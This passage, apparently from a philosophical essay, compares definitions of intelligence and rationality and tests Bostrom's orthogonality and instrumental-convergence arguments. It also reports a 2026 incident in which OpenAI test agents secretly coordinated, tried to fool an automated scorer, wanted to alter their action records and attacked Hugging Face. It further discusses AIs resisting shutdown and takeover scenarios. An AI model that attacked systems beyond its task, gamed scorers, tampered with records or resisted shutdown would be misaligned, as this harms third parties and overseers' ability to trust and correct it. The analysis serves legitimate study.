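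The definition does provide a test, though. Limited hardware excuses a mistake only if no other program on the same hardware would do better overall. Ada fails this test, because saying "60%" every time takes no more memory or effort than saying "95%", and it scores better. People who say that a positive test means a 95% chance of disease may have a better excuse. Ignoring how rare things are saves effort and might work well enough for most of everyday life, though somebody would have to show that it does.

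### Every environment at once

A bounded optimal chess program may be useless at everything except chess, since Russell's definition leaves the choice of environments to the designer. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) instead covers every environment that a computer program could generate. Put in words, it is that "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Yudkowsky quotes this in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* and prefers it to the 35 definitions by psychologists in a list that Legg compiled. He calls those black boxes with human parts inside, presumably because they explain intelligence by abilities, such as understanding, that need explaining themselves.

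The mathematical version gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π),

where the sum covers all the environments μ. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight. One can think of 2^(−K) as the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for every bit.

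With only two environments, the sum is easy to do:

| | Environment 1 (K = 1) | Environment 2 (K = 3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/2 | 1/8 | |
| Agent A's expected reward | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.45 + 0.025 = 0.475 |
| Agent B's expected reward | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 + 0.1125 = 0.4125 |

Agent A is more intelligent by this measure, although B does fairly well in both environments and A does very badly in the second. With equal weights, A would average 0.55 and B 0.75, so B would rank higher. A wins only if the simpler environment gets more than 70% of the total weight, and here it gets 80%. What the measure counts as intelligence therefore depends heavily on the choice of weights.

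Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They say that this "is generally considered the rational and intelligent thing to do", using both words for the same virtue. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an economic critique, welcomes their decision to tie intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the motivation for the formula. The principle could mislead researchers in a medical trial, for example. If half the patients never report back, the simplest hypothesis may be that they did as well as the others, but perhaps they dropped out because the treatment made them ill.

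The weights also depend on the programming language. A program that is short in one language may be longer in another. The difference can't exceed some fixed number of bits, but a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. In the example, a language that swapped the two values of K would give A 0.2125 and B 0.525.

Nobody can compute the true K in general, either. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, but some of these run forever, and no general method can identify all of those that do. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that estimates can get closer and closer to the true score without anyone knowing how close they are. A practical test therefore has to approximate the measure, for example by using a sample of randomly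 generated environments.

Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that would score highest. It considers every program that could have produced what it has observed, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence* presents AIXI as a way to combine learning with rational behaviour. No computer could run AIXI, but it shows that Legg and Hutter are measuring how close an agent comes to perfect rationality when it starts out expecting a simple world.

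None of this requires the agent to say what it believes, and in a single environment an agent can do well without epistemic rationality. Ben turned down his bet on a delivery because he put the chance of success at 60%. Somebody who put it at 10% would also have declined, and would have done exactly as well as Ben despite being badly wrong.

A wider range of bets would reveal the difference. Suppose the bet still pays 100 but its price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each person accepts whenever they expect a profit. On average, Ben makes 18 per offer, Ada makes 11.9 and the pessimist makes 5.5. If *p* is the true probability and *q* is the probability a person believes, the average loss from being wrong is 100 × (*q* − *p*)² ÷ 2, which is 50 times the miscalibration term in the Brier score. An agent that has to act in enough different situations does worse because of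 its false beliefs, at least those that affect what it does. Legg and Hutter's definition therefore includes a good deal of epistemic rationality as well as instrumental rationality.

### Counting in bits

Yudkowsky measures success by how improbable it would have been if nobody had been trying. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he ranks all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, then finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one that happened. Optimisation power in bits is log₂(1 ÷ fraction), or the number of times you would have to halve the set of outcomes to reach that fraction. If the fraction is 1/1,024, for example, the optimisation power is 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

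For example, a driver with seven parcels can deliver them in 5,040 different orders. She wants a short route, and only four other orders are at least as short as the one she chooses. Counting hers, the fraction is 5/5,040, or 1/1,008, which gives her just under 10 bits.

Her score depends on what you compare her with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such measures, assumes a default distribution, meaning the outcomes expected if the agent does nothing or something standard. If other drivers already pick at random from the 50 shortest routes, her route is in the best tenth of those they would have taken, and her score falls from 10 bits to 3.3. The default distribution affects the score much as the weights do in Legg and Hutter's formula.

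A driver who shuffled the parcels at random would also score 10 bits about once every 1,008 days. If a thousand drivers did this, one would probably look brilliant on the first day. Yudkowsky therefore suggests judging plans as well as outcomes. If you know what a plan is likely to lead to, or can watch the results many times, you can ask how unusual its expected value is among all possible plans. This excludes luck. Forecasters are scored over many events for the same reason, since Ada beats Ben on most individual deliveries.

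You also need to know what the agent wants. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a billion, so a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would get 30 bits for producing it. But usually nobody wanted it. Yudkowsky therefore requires that a guess about an agent's preferences make later events easier to predict. If you suppose that the driver wants short routes, you can predict roughly what she will do when the addresses change tomorrow, but supposing that the coin wanted its sequence doesn't help you predict the next 30 tosses.

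Even with luck excluded, optimisation power can come from resources rather than intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth, which also lets people achieve unlikely goals. Another reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The money lets him get far more of what he wants than Einstein can, but doesn't make him more intelligent. Yudkowsky therefore divides optimisation power by the resources used, and defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

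Dividing by resources corrects for the bank account, but it is hard to do properly. Hanson thought it made little sense, because time, memory and money contribute to results in different ways and don't add up to a single quantity.

Dividing bits by the number of tries also gives strange results. Someone who tries *n* options at random and keeps the best will get about log₂ *n* bits, so a thousand tries yield about 10 bits and a million yield about 20. Both searches use the same mindless method, but the bits per try fall from 0.01 to 0.00002, which makes the longer search 500 times less intelligent by this measure. It might be better to compare the number of options an agent considered with the number a random search would have needed to do as well.

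The idea behind the division is still a good one. Natural selection produced bees and beavers only by trying out enormous numbers of variations on living things, while an engineer can reject most bad designs by thinking about them. Yudkowsky therefore regards natural selection as a powerful optimiser that is unbelievably stupid by human standards.

"Cross-domain" excludes specialists. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job, whereas a person can learn from watching both. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess, but as Yudkowsky remarks, Kasparov could easily have won by kicking the computer off the table if the rules had allowed any means. Deep Blue searched only chess positions, so it couldn't have foreseen or prevented the kick. Ada, who is excellent at puzzles but poor at bets, has a mild version of the same limitation. But somebody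 still has to decide which domains count and how much, which brings back the problem of weights.

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky prefers to talk about squeezing the future into a narrow range rather than achieving goals. The word "goal" leads people to ask whether some goals are better than others, or what wisdom it would take to judge between them. He thinks these questions stop making sense if you imagine a physical process that narrows down what happens. One reader objected that his own mind is not an optimisation process of this kind. Yudkowsky agreed that humans don't maximise expected utility, but he didn't think this affected the general idea. His vocabulary keeps the question of whether goals can be irrational out of the definition of intelligence, but doesn't answer it.

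### Learning fast and performing well

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He objects to definitions based on performance, however wide the range of tasks. He treats skilled performance as a product of intelligence, and a potentially misleading sign of it, because developers can give a system almost any amount of skill at a particular task if they build in enough knowledge or supply enough practice.

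Suppose that two programs reach the same standard at chess, one after 500 games and the other after five million. They now play equally well, but Chollet would consider the first far more intelligent. A complete table of the best moves would beat them both, yet he would give it no credit, because somebody else did all the work of filling it in. In simplified form, his formula scores a system on each task by

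difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and averages the results. The difficulty of generalising is greater when a task goes further beyond what the system has already practised. Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of programs, so his exact measure is as impossible to compute as Legg and Hutter's.

He therefore designed a practical test, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rules involve only basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each puzzle has a new rule, so memorising old ones shouldn't help much.

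AI systems have now almost completely solved this version. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-3. It replaces the puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions, so players have to work out both the aim and how to achieve it. People can solve all of these games, but the leading AI models scored under 1% at release.

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 would be strong evidence that a system can handle games it hasn't seen, but weaker evidence that it learns efficiently. The score wouldn't show how much the system practiced similar games during training. Its developers might also have given it software for keeping track of a game, which would presumably count as prior knowledge in Chollet's formula.

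The two versions of the test also correspond to different sides of the argument about intelligence and rationality. The original grids closely resemble IQ test items, while a player of ARC-AGI-3 is close to Russell and Norvig's agent, exploring an unfamiliar environment and choosing what to do next. But neither version requires the player to state its confidence, so a system could do well on both and still be as overconfident as Ada.

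Chollet's definition would probably favour Ada over Ben. Ben may have needed years of watching deliveries to arrive at his 60%, while Ada would learn the figure much faster once she looked for it. Ben forecasts better at present, but Ada is the more efficient learner of most things. (If she turned out to be very slow to learn to doubt herself, her low efficiency at that one skill would bring down her average.)

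### How an intelligent agent can choose badly

The definitions differ in how far they merge intelligence with rationality. One way to compare them is to ask how an agent that scores very highly on each could still make a bad choice:

| Definition of intelligence | How a highly intelligent agent could still choose badly |
|---|---|
| success on intelligence tests (Newell) | easily, because the tests hardly involve choosing |
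| efficiency in acquiring skills (Chollet) | it hasn't yet learned the skill that the choice requires |
| efficient cross-domain optimisation (Yudkowsky) | the choice falls outside the domains it handles well |
| reward across all computable environments (Legg and Hutter) | the environment is complicated and so has little weight |
| bounded optimality (Russell) | a better choice would take more computation than it can afford |
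| perfect rationality | it can't, though a good choice may turn out badly |

Under Bostrom's definition and those in the last three rows, intelligence is a form of instrumental rationality. Yudkowsky's definition is close, since an agent must choose well in many domains to count as intelligent, but he also requires it to use its resources efficiently. Newell and Chollet keep intelligence and rationality apart. A test like Newell's leaves out most decisions, while Chollet separates the ability to learn how to decide from the decisions themselves.

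None of these definitions leaves room for substantive rationality, because each takes the performance measure, the rewards or the agent's preferences as given. The robot that empties its bag onto the carpet could get the highest possible score under any of them.

The definitions in the last four rows also rule out an agent that is highly intelligent but a poor judge of most things. But people usually call a real system intelligent because of its results on exams, puzzles and programming tasks, and nobody calculates Υ or searches through every possible program first. A system can do very well on those tasks without showing that it chooses well when nobody has set the problem for it.

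## Which concept does the argument about dangerous AI need?

The best-known argument that very capable AI could be dangerous depends on instrumental rationality, which Bostrom calls "intelligence" when he sets out the argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. The two main steps are that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, and that agents with very different final goals would often want the same things, such as resources, as means to achieve them. Critics reply that the argument works only if the meaning of "intelligence" broadens halfway through.

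### Any goal at any level of skill

The first step in the argument is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A brilliant planner could devote itself to curing diseases, counting the grains of sand on a beach, or making as many paperclips as possible.

If "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, the thesis is easy to accept. Planning is a search for actions that lead to some result, and the search works much the same way whatever the result is. Software that finds the fastest route to a hospital will also find the fastest route to a bank somebody wants to rob.

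The thesis has a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that developers are equally likely to build every agent on the graph, or that they could easily give a system the goal they wanted. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI that counts sand than one with human-like values, but that was years before companies began training AI systems on huge amounts of human writing.

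If beliefs alone can't motivate anyone, as the philosopher David Hume thought, then even a very clever agent could find out what is worth doing and not want to do it. Bostrom says that the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. An agent's existing desires might outweigh any motivation that came from its new beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming beliefs about what is worth doing.

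### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Parfit's man, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, shows why Bostrom prefers the word "intelligence" to "rationality". Suppose the man needs dental treatment and can have an agonising version on Tuesday or a nearly painless one on Wednesday. On Monday he books the Tuesday appointment, because he doesn't yet care about that pain. On Tuesday he cares about his present pain as much as anyone would, so he wants to cancel. He will then prefer to rebook for the following Tuesday, and if he carries on like this he will never have his teeth fixed. If he were good at planning, he would foresee the problem and pay the dentist a deposit on Monday, large enough to stop him from cancelling.

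The man's deposit is a clever solution to a problem that most people think he shouldn't have. Bostrom only needs readers to agree that the man isn't necessarily unintelligent.

If Bostrom had written "rationality" instead of "intelligence", anyone who agreed with Parfit that some preferences are irrational could have replied that a fully rational machine would never want to sacrifice everyone for paperclips. Bostrom argues similarly that even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, an agent might plan perfectly but lack the faculty needed to understand them. He focuses on planning skill because it helps predict what a system would do, and a system that didn't meet a philosophical standard of rationality could still be very powerful.

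This defence works, but it leaves open whether the AI systems that people actually build would lack that faculty.

### Different goals, similar plans

The second step is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources. A machine whose final goal is to count sand would stop counting if someone switched it off or gave it a different goal, and it could count faster with more computers and better sensors.

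Even a modest goal can lead an agent to use a lot of resources. Suppose an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count, and then to check it again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the agent gives up nothing it cares about by checking, it has no reason to stop.

An agent needs more skill for the convergence thesis to apply to it than for the orthogonality thesis to apply. A very poor planner can have any of a wide range of goals, but an agent will seek resources as a means only if it sees that they would help. It therefore needs reasonably accurate beliefs as well as good planning.

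The AI's beliefs don't have to be perfect, though. Suppose an agent gives a 60% chance to rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance to no rain. A bookmaker offers it two tickets at 55 each, one that pays 100 if it rains and one that pays 100 if it doesn't. The agent considers both good value, so it buys them for 110 and is certain to get back only 100. Philosophers often use examples like this to show that beliefs should obey the laws of probability. Bostrom replies that an agent which doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker may have little reason to make the effort of correcting its beliefs. He adds that an agent with reliable advisers may not need much intelligence of its own. As an example of intelligence becoming less useful, he mentions the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its brain after it settles on a rock.

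Bostrom concedes that even a superintelligent agent might have gaps in its instrumental rationality. This doesn't weaken the orthogonality thesis, but it makes the convergence thesis harder to apply. A system might plan scientific research brilliantly but never consider how its own situation affects the results. It would have a good reason to avoid being switched off, but it wouldn't notice. To predict that a system will resist its operators, one needs to know that it plans well about its own future in particular, and calling it "superintelligent" doesn't establish that.

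The steps of the argument therefore need different things:

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| An intelligent agent could have almost any final goal | instrumental rationality, at any level |
| It would probably seek resources and resist interference | instrumental rationality about its own future, and a goal that such aims would serve |
| It would succeed despite human opposition | enough breadth of skill, and enough power, to defeat people |
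| The outcome would be terrible for people | a final goal that gives them too little weight |

### Three meanings in one book

An argument can go wrong when a word changes its meaning between premises. For example, one could argue that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark. Both premises are true only because "light" means "not heavy" in the first and "pale" in the second.

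*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, which finds three senses of "intelligence" in Bostrom's later book, argues that the book makes this kind of mistake. It reconstructs the part of his argument about danger as four premises:

1. People will probably develop superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds human performance in almost every domain, within decades or centuries.
2. Some superintelligent agent will then probably gain such an advantage that nobody on Earth can stop it.
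3. It would probably take control of most of the resources in the reachable universe.
4. It would probably use them in ways that conflict with human values.

Bostrom supports the second premise partly by arguing that a superintelligence would be better than people at designing AI, and so could improve itself faster and faster. It would also acquire "superpowers" such as hacking and social manipulation. The critique rates how plausible these claims are under each sense of the word:

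| Claim | Able to do nearly all human cognitive tasks | A single quantity of mental effectiveness | Skill at prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast self-improvement | highly unlikely | likely | unclear |
| All the superpowers | highly likely | highly unlikely | highly unlikely |
| Absurd final goals | highly unlikely | unclear | likely |
| Final goals that never change | unlikely | unclear | likely |

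No column makes every claim likely, so the critique concludes that Bostrom has to keep switching columns.

The ratings are the critic's own judgements, and some of them look wrong. On self-improvement, for example, the critic says that intelligence can grow exponentially only if it is a single quantity. A reader replies that an AI could improve several abilities at once, and simple arithmetic supports this. If a system has two skills that both start at 100, and each grows every month by a tenth of the other's current level, both will reach about 314 after a year and keep growing exponentially. But if the second skill is stuck at 100, the first gains only 10 a month and reaches 220. Someone who doubts that AI could improve itself very quickly therefore needs to point to a bottleneck, such as the time it takes to run experiments, and not just say that intelligence has many parts.

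The rating for superpowers in the last column depends on how much planning skill the critic has in mind. A planner that knows nothing about people can't manipulate them, but one that is good at reaching goals across a wide range of environments, as Legg and Hutter's definition requires, can usually learn what it needs to know. Skill that broad would probably include most of the superpowers.

The rating for absurd goals in the first column is the hardest to assess. The critique argues that it is extraordinarily unlikely that an agent could discuss moral dilemmas, write good poetry and examine its own desires, yet remain convinced that it had reason only to make paperclips. The same reader answers that some famous intellectuals understood literature and moral philosophy deeply and still wanted terrible things. This is fair evidence that reflection doesn't guarantee good goals, but none of those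 intellectuals had a goal as absurd as making only paperclips.

### Can the machine question its own goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a similar charge against a shorter version of the argument. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

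Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". In the first premise, the word means general intelligence, the human kind but greater. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. They look for a single sense that would make both premises true.

The second premise seems doubtful if "intelligence" means general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, and somebody brought up to count sand might come to think it was pointless. A mind that far exceeded ours in almost every domain ought to be able to do the same.

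Instrumental intelligence seems to cause trouble for the first. A program can play superhuman chess and know nothing about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it could win more often if it had extra computers or if nobody could switch it off. Müller and Cannon call this moving between "frames". They compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can step back from the chessboard to think about its electricity supply would stop before asking whether chess matters.

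Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent machine could consider whether its final goal was a good one, but would use its present goal as the standard for comparison. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips, considering whether to protect ecosystems instead, will compare the two options by how many paperclips each would lead to. It will therefore nearly always keep its present goal.

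Häggström's exception illustrates the rule well. A more powerful AI captures the machine and orders it to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the machine refuses, its captor will destroy the machine and every paperclip the captor can find. If it agrees, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of a mountain. The machine should give up its goal, because that is the best way to get paperclips.

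This is a good answer to why the machine would stop where it does. It thinks about the off switch because being switched off would affect how often it wins. The general isn't a counterexample either. She considers a wider situation than the soldier does, but she does so to win the war, and she could be excellent at this without ever asking whether the war is worth winning.

The machine could also think about ethics, and would probably have to in order to predict people. A commenter in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a LessWrong discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, points out that an agent can consider a proposition without being moved by it. Another commenter, who believes in objective moral truths, grants that a machine built to make paperclips could discover that making them was wrong. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and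 it doesn't cover the agent's moral beliefs.

Häggström says the discovery would change what the machine does only if there are objective moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but he admits that if it holds, most of his reply fails. He also admits that his reply is slightly circular, because he assumes that a stable final goal is possible.

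Even if the Tall Order were true, people might not be safe. If the true morality required only maximising pleasure, a superintelligence might replace human beings with something that felt more pleasure. Häggström concludes that the possibility of the Tall Order lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. For example, if somebody would otherwise put the risk at 10%, but thinks there is a 30% chance that the Tall Order is true and would keep people safe, their estimate should fall to 7%.

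The LessWrong discussion also contains a possible counterexample to Müller and Cannon. AIXI-tl, a computable version of the ideal agent AIXI that would need far too much computation to build, would act well in a huge range of environments and never change its goal. Müller and Cannon's side answers that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all, so it can't show that such reasoning leaves goals stable. That is true, but it helps Häggström's case in another way, because it means an agent can have broad skill without being able to question its goal.

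So the charge that the argument is invalid seems to fail. One concept can serve throughout, namely skill at prediction and choice that is both broad and much greater than ours. It covers more than a chess program's skill, but doesn't have to include everything that people do with their minds. The argument then becomes:

1. AI systems could become much better than people at prediction and choice, in most of the domains that matter for getting one's way.
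2. A system with that much skill could have final goals that give no weight to human welfare.
3. For many such goals, it would help to gain resources and prevent people from interfering.
4. People might fail to give the system safe goals, and then fail to stop it.
5. So there is some risk of catastrophe.

Making the argument valid requires a modest conclusion, one that doesn't specify how large the risk is. The orthogonality thesis can't help with that, because showing that an agent is possible doesn't show how likely anyone is to build it. The fourth premise is also weaker than Müller and Cannon's version, in which superintelligent AI would definitely be out of control. One commenter objected that most people who worry about AI believe only that it could be, and someone replying for the paper accepted that this changes the structure of the argument.

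Häggström's reply also depends on the machine having a settled goal that governs all its thinking. People rarely have one; they try out different ambitions and let others influence them, which Häggström attributes partly to confusion about what they want. If an AI system were equally unsettled, reflection might well change its goals, though not necessarily for the better.

### Steering, services and power

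Some writers have tried to clarify the argument by replacing the word "intelligence". Yudkowsky has long complained that the word makes people think of book learning. In his essay *The Power of Intelligence* he objects to contrasting intelligence with charisma, as if charisma came from somewhere other than the brain. Readers who make this contrast may picture a superintelligent machine as an unworldly professor whom any practical person could outwit.

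Yudkowsky also thinks the everyday scale of intelligence is misleading. *My Childhood Role Model* describes a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. If the line also includes a mouse and a chimpanzee, the idiot and Einstein are very close together, with a lot of room beyond Einstein. Yudkowsky was shocked when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter looked at his diagram and said that Einstein should be much further to the right. Yudkowsky may be right that there is plenty of room above us, but a single line makes it hard to show a system that is far better than Einstein at some things and worse than a child at others.

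Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divide intelligence into prediction, which is working out what you will observe, and steering, which is finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. This is almost the same as skill at prediction and choice, and it makes the orthogonality thesis easier to see. Good predictors tend to agree, because they are all predicting the same world. Anyone who forecasts Ada and Ben's deliveries well but can't tell them apart will end up near 60%. But people who steer equally well can bring about completely different outcomes, because they may want different things. The main drawback is that "steering" suggests a driver with a fixed destination, which some capable systems may not have.

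Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions whether a superintelligence has to be a single agent pursuing goals. He suggests that AI may develop as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task such as translating a document or designing a chip. Together, they could do everything people expect of a superintelligence, including developing new services. He describes a system by its task and by how much time and computing power it may use, rather than by how intelligent it is.

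Drexler also points out that the orthogonality thesis limits the convergence thesis. If a very capable system can have any goal, it can have a small one with a deadline, and taking over the world would be pointless for that goal. This is a good objection to anyone who expects every capable system to seek power. But Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips shows that a small goal isn't always enough, because the goal itself has to include limits on time and resources. Calling a system a "service" can also make it sound more contained than it is, especially if people give it a long task and let it decide how to proceed.

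Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, prefer to talk about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today are far more powerful than their distant ancestors, mostly because they have better technology. Similarly, an AI system's power depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do, and they can limit that power without making the system less capable.

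"Power" is the best of these words for the claim that people might lose control, because that is a claim about power. It is less useful for explaining how they would lose control. Bostrom worries that a good enough planner would find ways to gain power that nobody had meant to give it, and discussing this still requires a word for planning skill. "Power" also doesn't distinguish a powerful system that does what its operators want from one that doesn't.

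### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they learned.

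OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill that mistakenly included some impossible tasks. The agents weren't supposed to be able to contact one another, but about 1,200 found a way and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had got the answer, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

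As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were worried about. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

(Words like "believed" refer here to what the agents wrote in their reasoning and how they acted. The numbers are approximate, because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable.)

Calling the agents intelligent helps to explain how they managed the attack. They solved hard technical problems, divided up the work and built on one another's results. METR thinks that as a group they reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. But calling them intelligent makes it easy to miss that they predicted the scorer badly and steered very energetically, spending days on an obstacle that didn't exist.

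"Instrumentally rational" describes the mistake better. Suppose an agent thought there was a 95% chance that the scorer would check its method. Submitting the answer would then seem to offer a 5% chance of passing, so it would make sense to keep looking for a trick that offered 20%. In fact, submitting the answer would have worked. Like Ada when she accepts her bet, the agent would be choosing sensibly based on a false belief. The belief was also hard to test, because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer.

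Other behaviour is harder to call rational. Many of the agents wanted to alter the records of their actions, yet showed little interest in hiding their written reasoning, which a thorough scorer could also have read. This looks like one of the gaps in rationality that Bostrom concedes are possible.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. That was a poor choice if each agent cared only about its own score, but reasonable if it cared about the group's success. Calling an agent "instrumentally rational" doesn't settle which goals to judge it by, or what to count as the agent. Bostrom suggested in 2012 that, for software that can copy itself, it might sometimes make more sense to identify an agent by its goals than by any particular copy. Seen as one agent, the group was making sensible sacrifices. However, METR also found conflicts and duplicated work,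 so the group hardly acted as a single well-organised agent.

Saying that the agents had bad goals adds something important, because they didn't attack Hugging Face out of ignorance. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help with the cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Cotra, one of the investigators, says in a personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), that agents were often eager to help the group even when doing so didn't help with their own tasks.

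But "bad goals" also suggests malice, or a goal as strange as counting sand. The agents had ordinary goals, such as passing a test and helping their colleagues, but gave too little weight to staying within their limits. A commenter on Cotra's essay wonders whether the systems were just trying very hard to complete the task, and found that communicating and hiding information were useful side-goals. This resembles instrumental convergence on a small scale, but it is weak evidence for Bostrom's thesis because the agents all had much the same goal to begin with.

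The case also bears on Müller and Cannon's question. These agents could identify an action as unethical, but most took part anyway. Their behavior is a reason to doubt that a system that can think about ethics will be guided by it, although they were not superintelligent and writing that something is unethical may not require much moral understanding. At least one agent refused, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong discussion of the report, quotes its conclusion that the activity was malicious.

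Other people described the attack mainly as a failure of control, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's way of talking. In Every's newsletter *Agents Find a Way* (2026), published two weeks before METR's report, Every's chief executive, Dan Shipper, points out that OpenAI had trained the model to be unusually persistent, removed its safeguards against hacking and asked it to hack something, so of course it used the weaknesses it found. This is probably the most useful description for someone who has to secure the next test, but it doesn't explain why hundreds of agents went after a company that had nothing to do with their instructions. Each agent also had a limited task, as one of Drexler's services would, but still went beyond it.

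Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* mentions Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as in this case, and a true "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and is trying to evade human control. In every case METR saw where agents wrote about altering their records, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But Cotra thinks the attack was more than halfway to an AI takeover, partly because if the agents had happened to focus on the human investigators, they could easily have tried to fool them. If she is right, the agents already had much of the skill they would have needed to go rogue in Hammond's sense, but were using it for another purpose.

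## Do AI systems that solve hard problems also judge and choose well?

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face solved hard technical problems but badly misjudged the scorer they were trying to fool, which is roughly how Ada behaves. One incident can't show whether language models in general have this gap between problem-solving and judgment, and test results are mixed. The best AI forecasting systems now predict events about as well as very good human forecasters. But models still change their answers in response to irrelevant details, and many of their mistakes are unlike human ones.

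### Errors that people don't make

Early studies tested language models on problems that psychologists give to people. According to Kraishan's *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), Binz and Schulz (2023) found several human-like errors in GPT-3, and Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) found that such errors had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

A wrong answer did not always reflect a bias. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes tests of GPT-3.5 in which many of the errors were not human-like. The model sometimes reasoned correctly but gave the wrong answer, or reasoned badly but gave the right one. In one case it worked out that one in 51 of those who test positive is ill, and then answered 40%, which few people would do.

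Later studies are much larger. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) covers eight biases in more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models. According to Kraishan, between 18% and 57% of the responses fitted the bias being tested.

Kraishan's own experiment also measured the direction of each error. It tested seven models from four developers on 30 short scenarios about management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had two versions, one of which added or changed a detail meant to trigger the bias. The model answered on a scale of 7 or 11 options. Its bias score is the shift in its average answer between the two versions, divided by the largest possible shift. For example, if the average moves from 4 to 5.6 on an 11-point scale, the score is 1.6 ÷ 10 = 0.16. The score is positive when the model's answers shift in the same direction as people's, and negative when they shift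 the other way.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | let a stray number pull their estimate | +0.16 |
| Framing | choose differently when the wording changes | −0.34 |
| Loss aversion | mind a loss more than an equal gain | −0.59 |
| Confirmation | favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.14 |
| Escalation of commitment | persist with a failing plan | −0.07 |
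| Availability | think things common if examples come to mind easily | −0.04 |

Anchoring was the only bias that clearly pushed the models in the same direction as people. Differences in wording (framing) reliably pushed them in the opposite direction from people, by about a third of the scale. The remaining figures are less certain because each rests on only five scenarios. Results for loss aversion varied so much across its five scenarios that the true average could be anywhere from −0.91 to just above zero.

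The experiment also gives each model its own bias score, which between-subjects experiments can't do for a person. A model starts each conversation afresh, so Kraishan could give the same model both versions ten times each without one version affecting its answers to the other.

### Knowing a rule and using it

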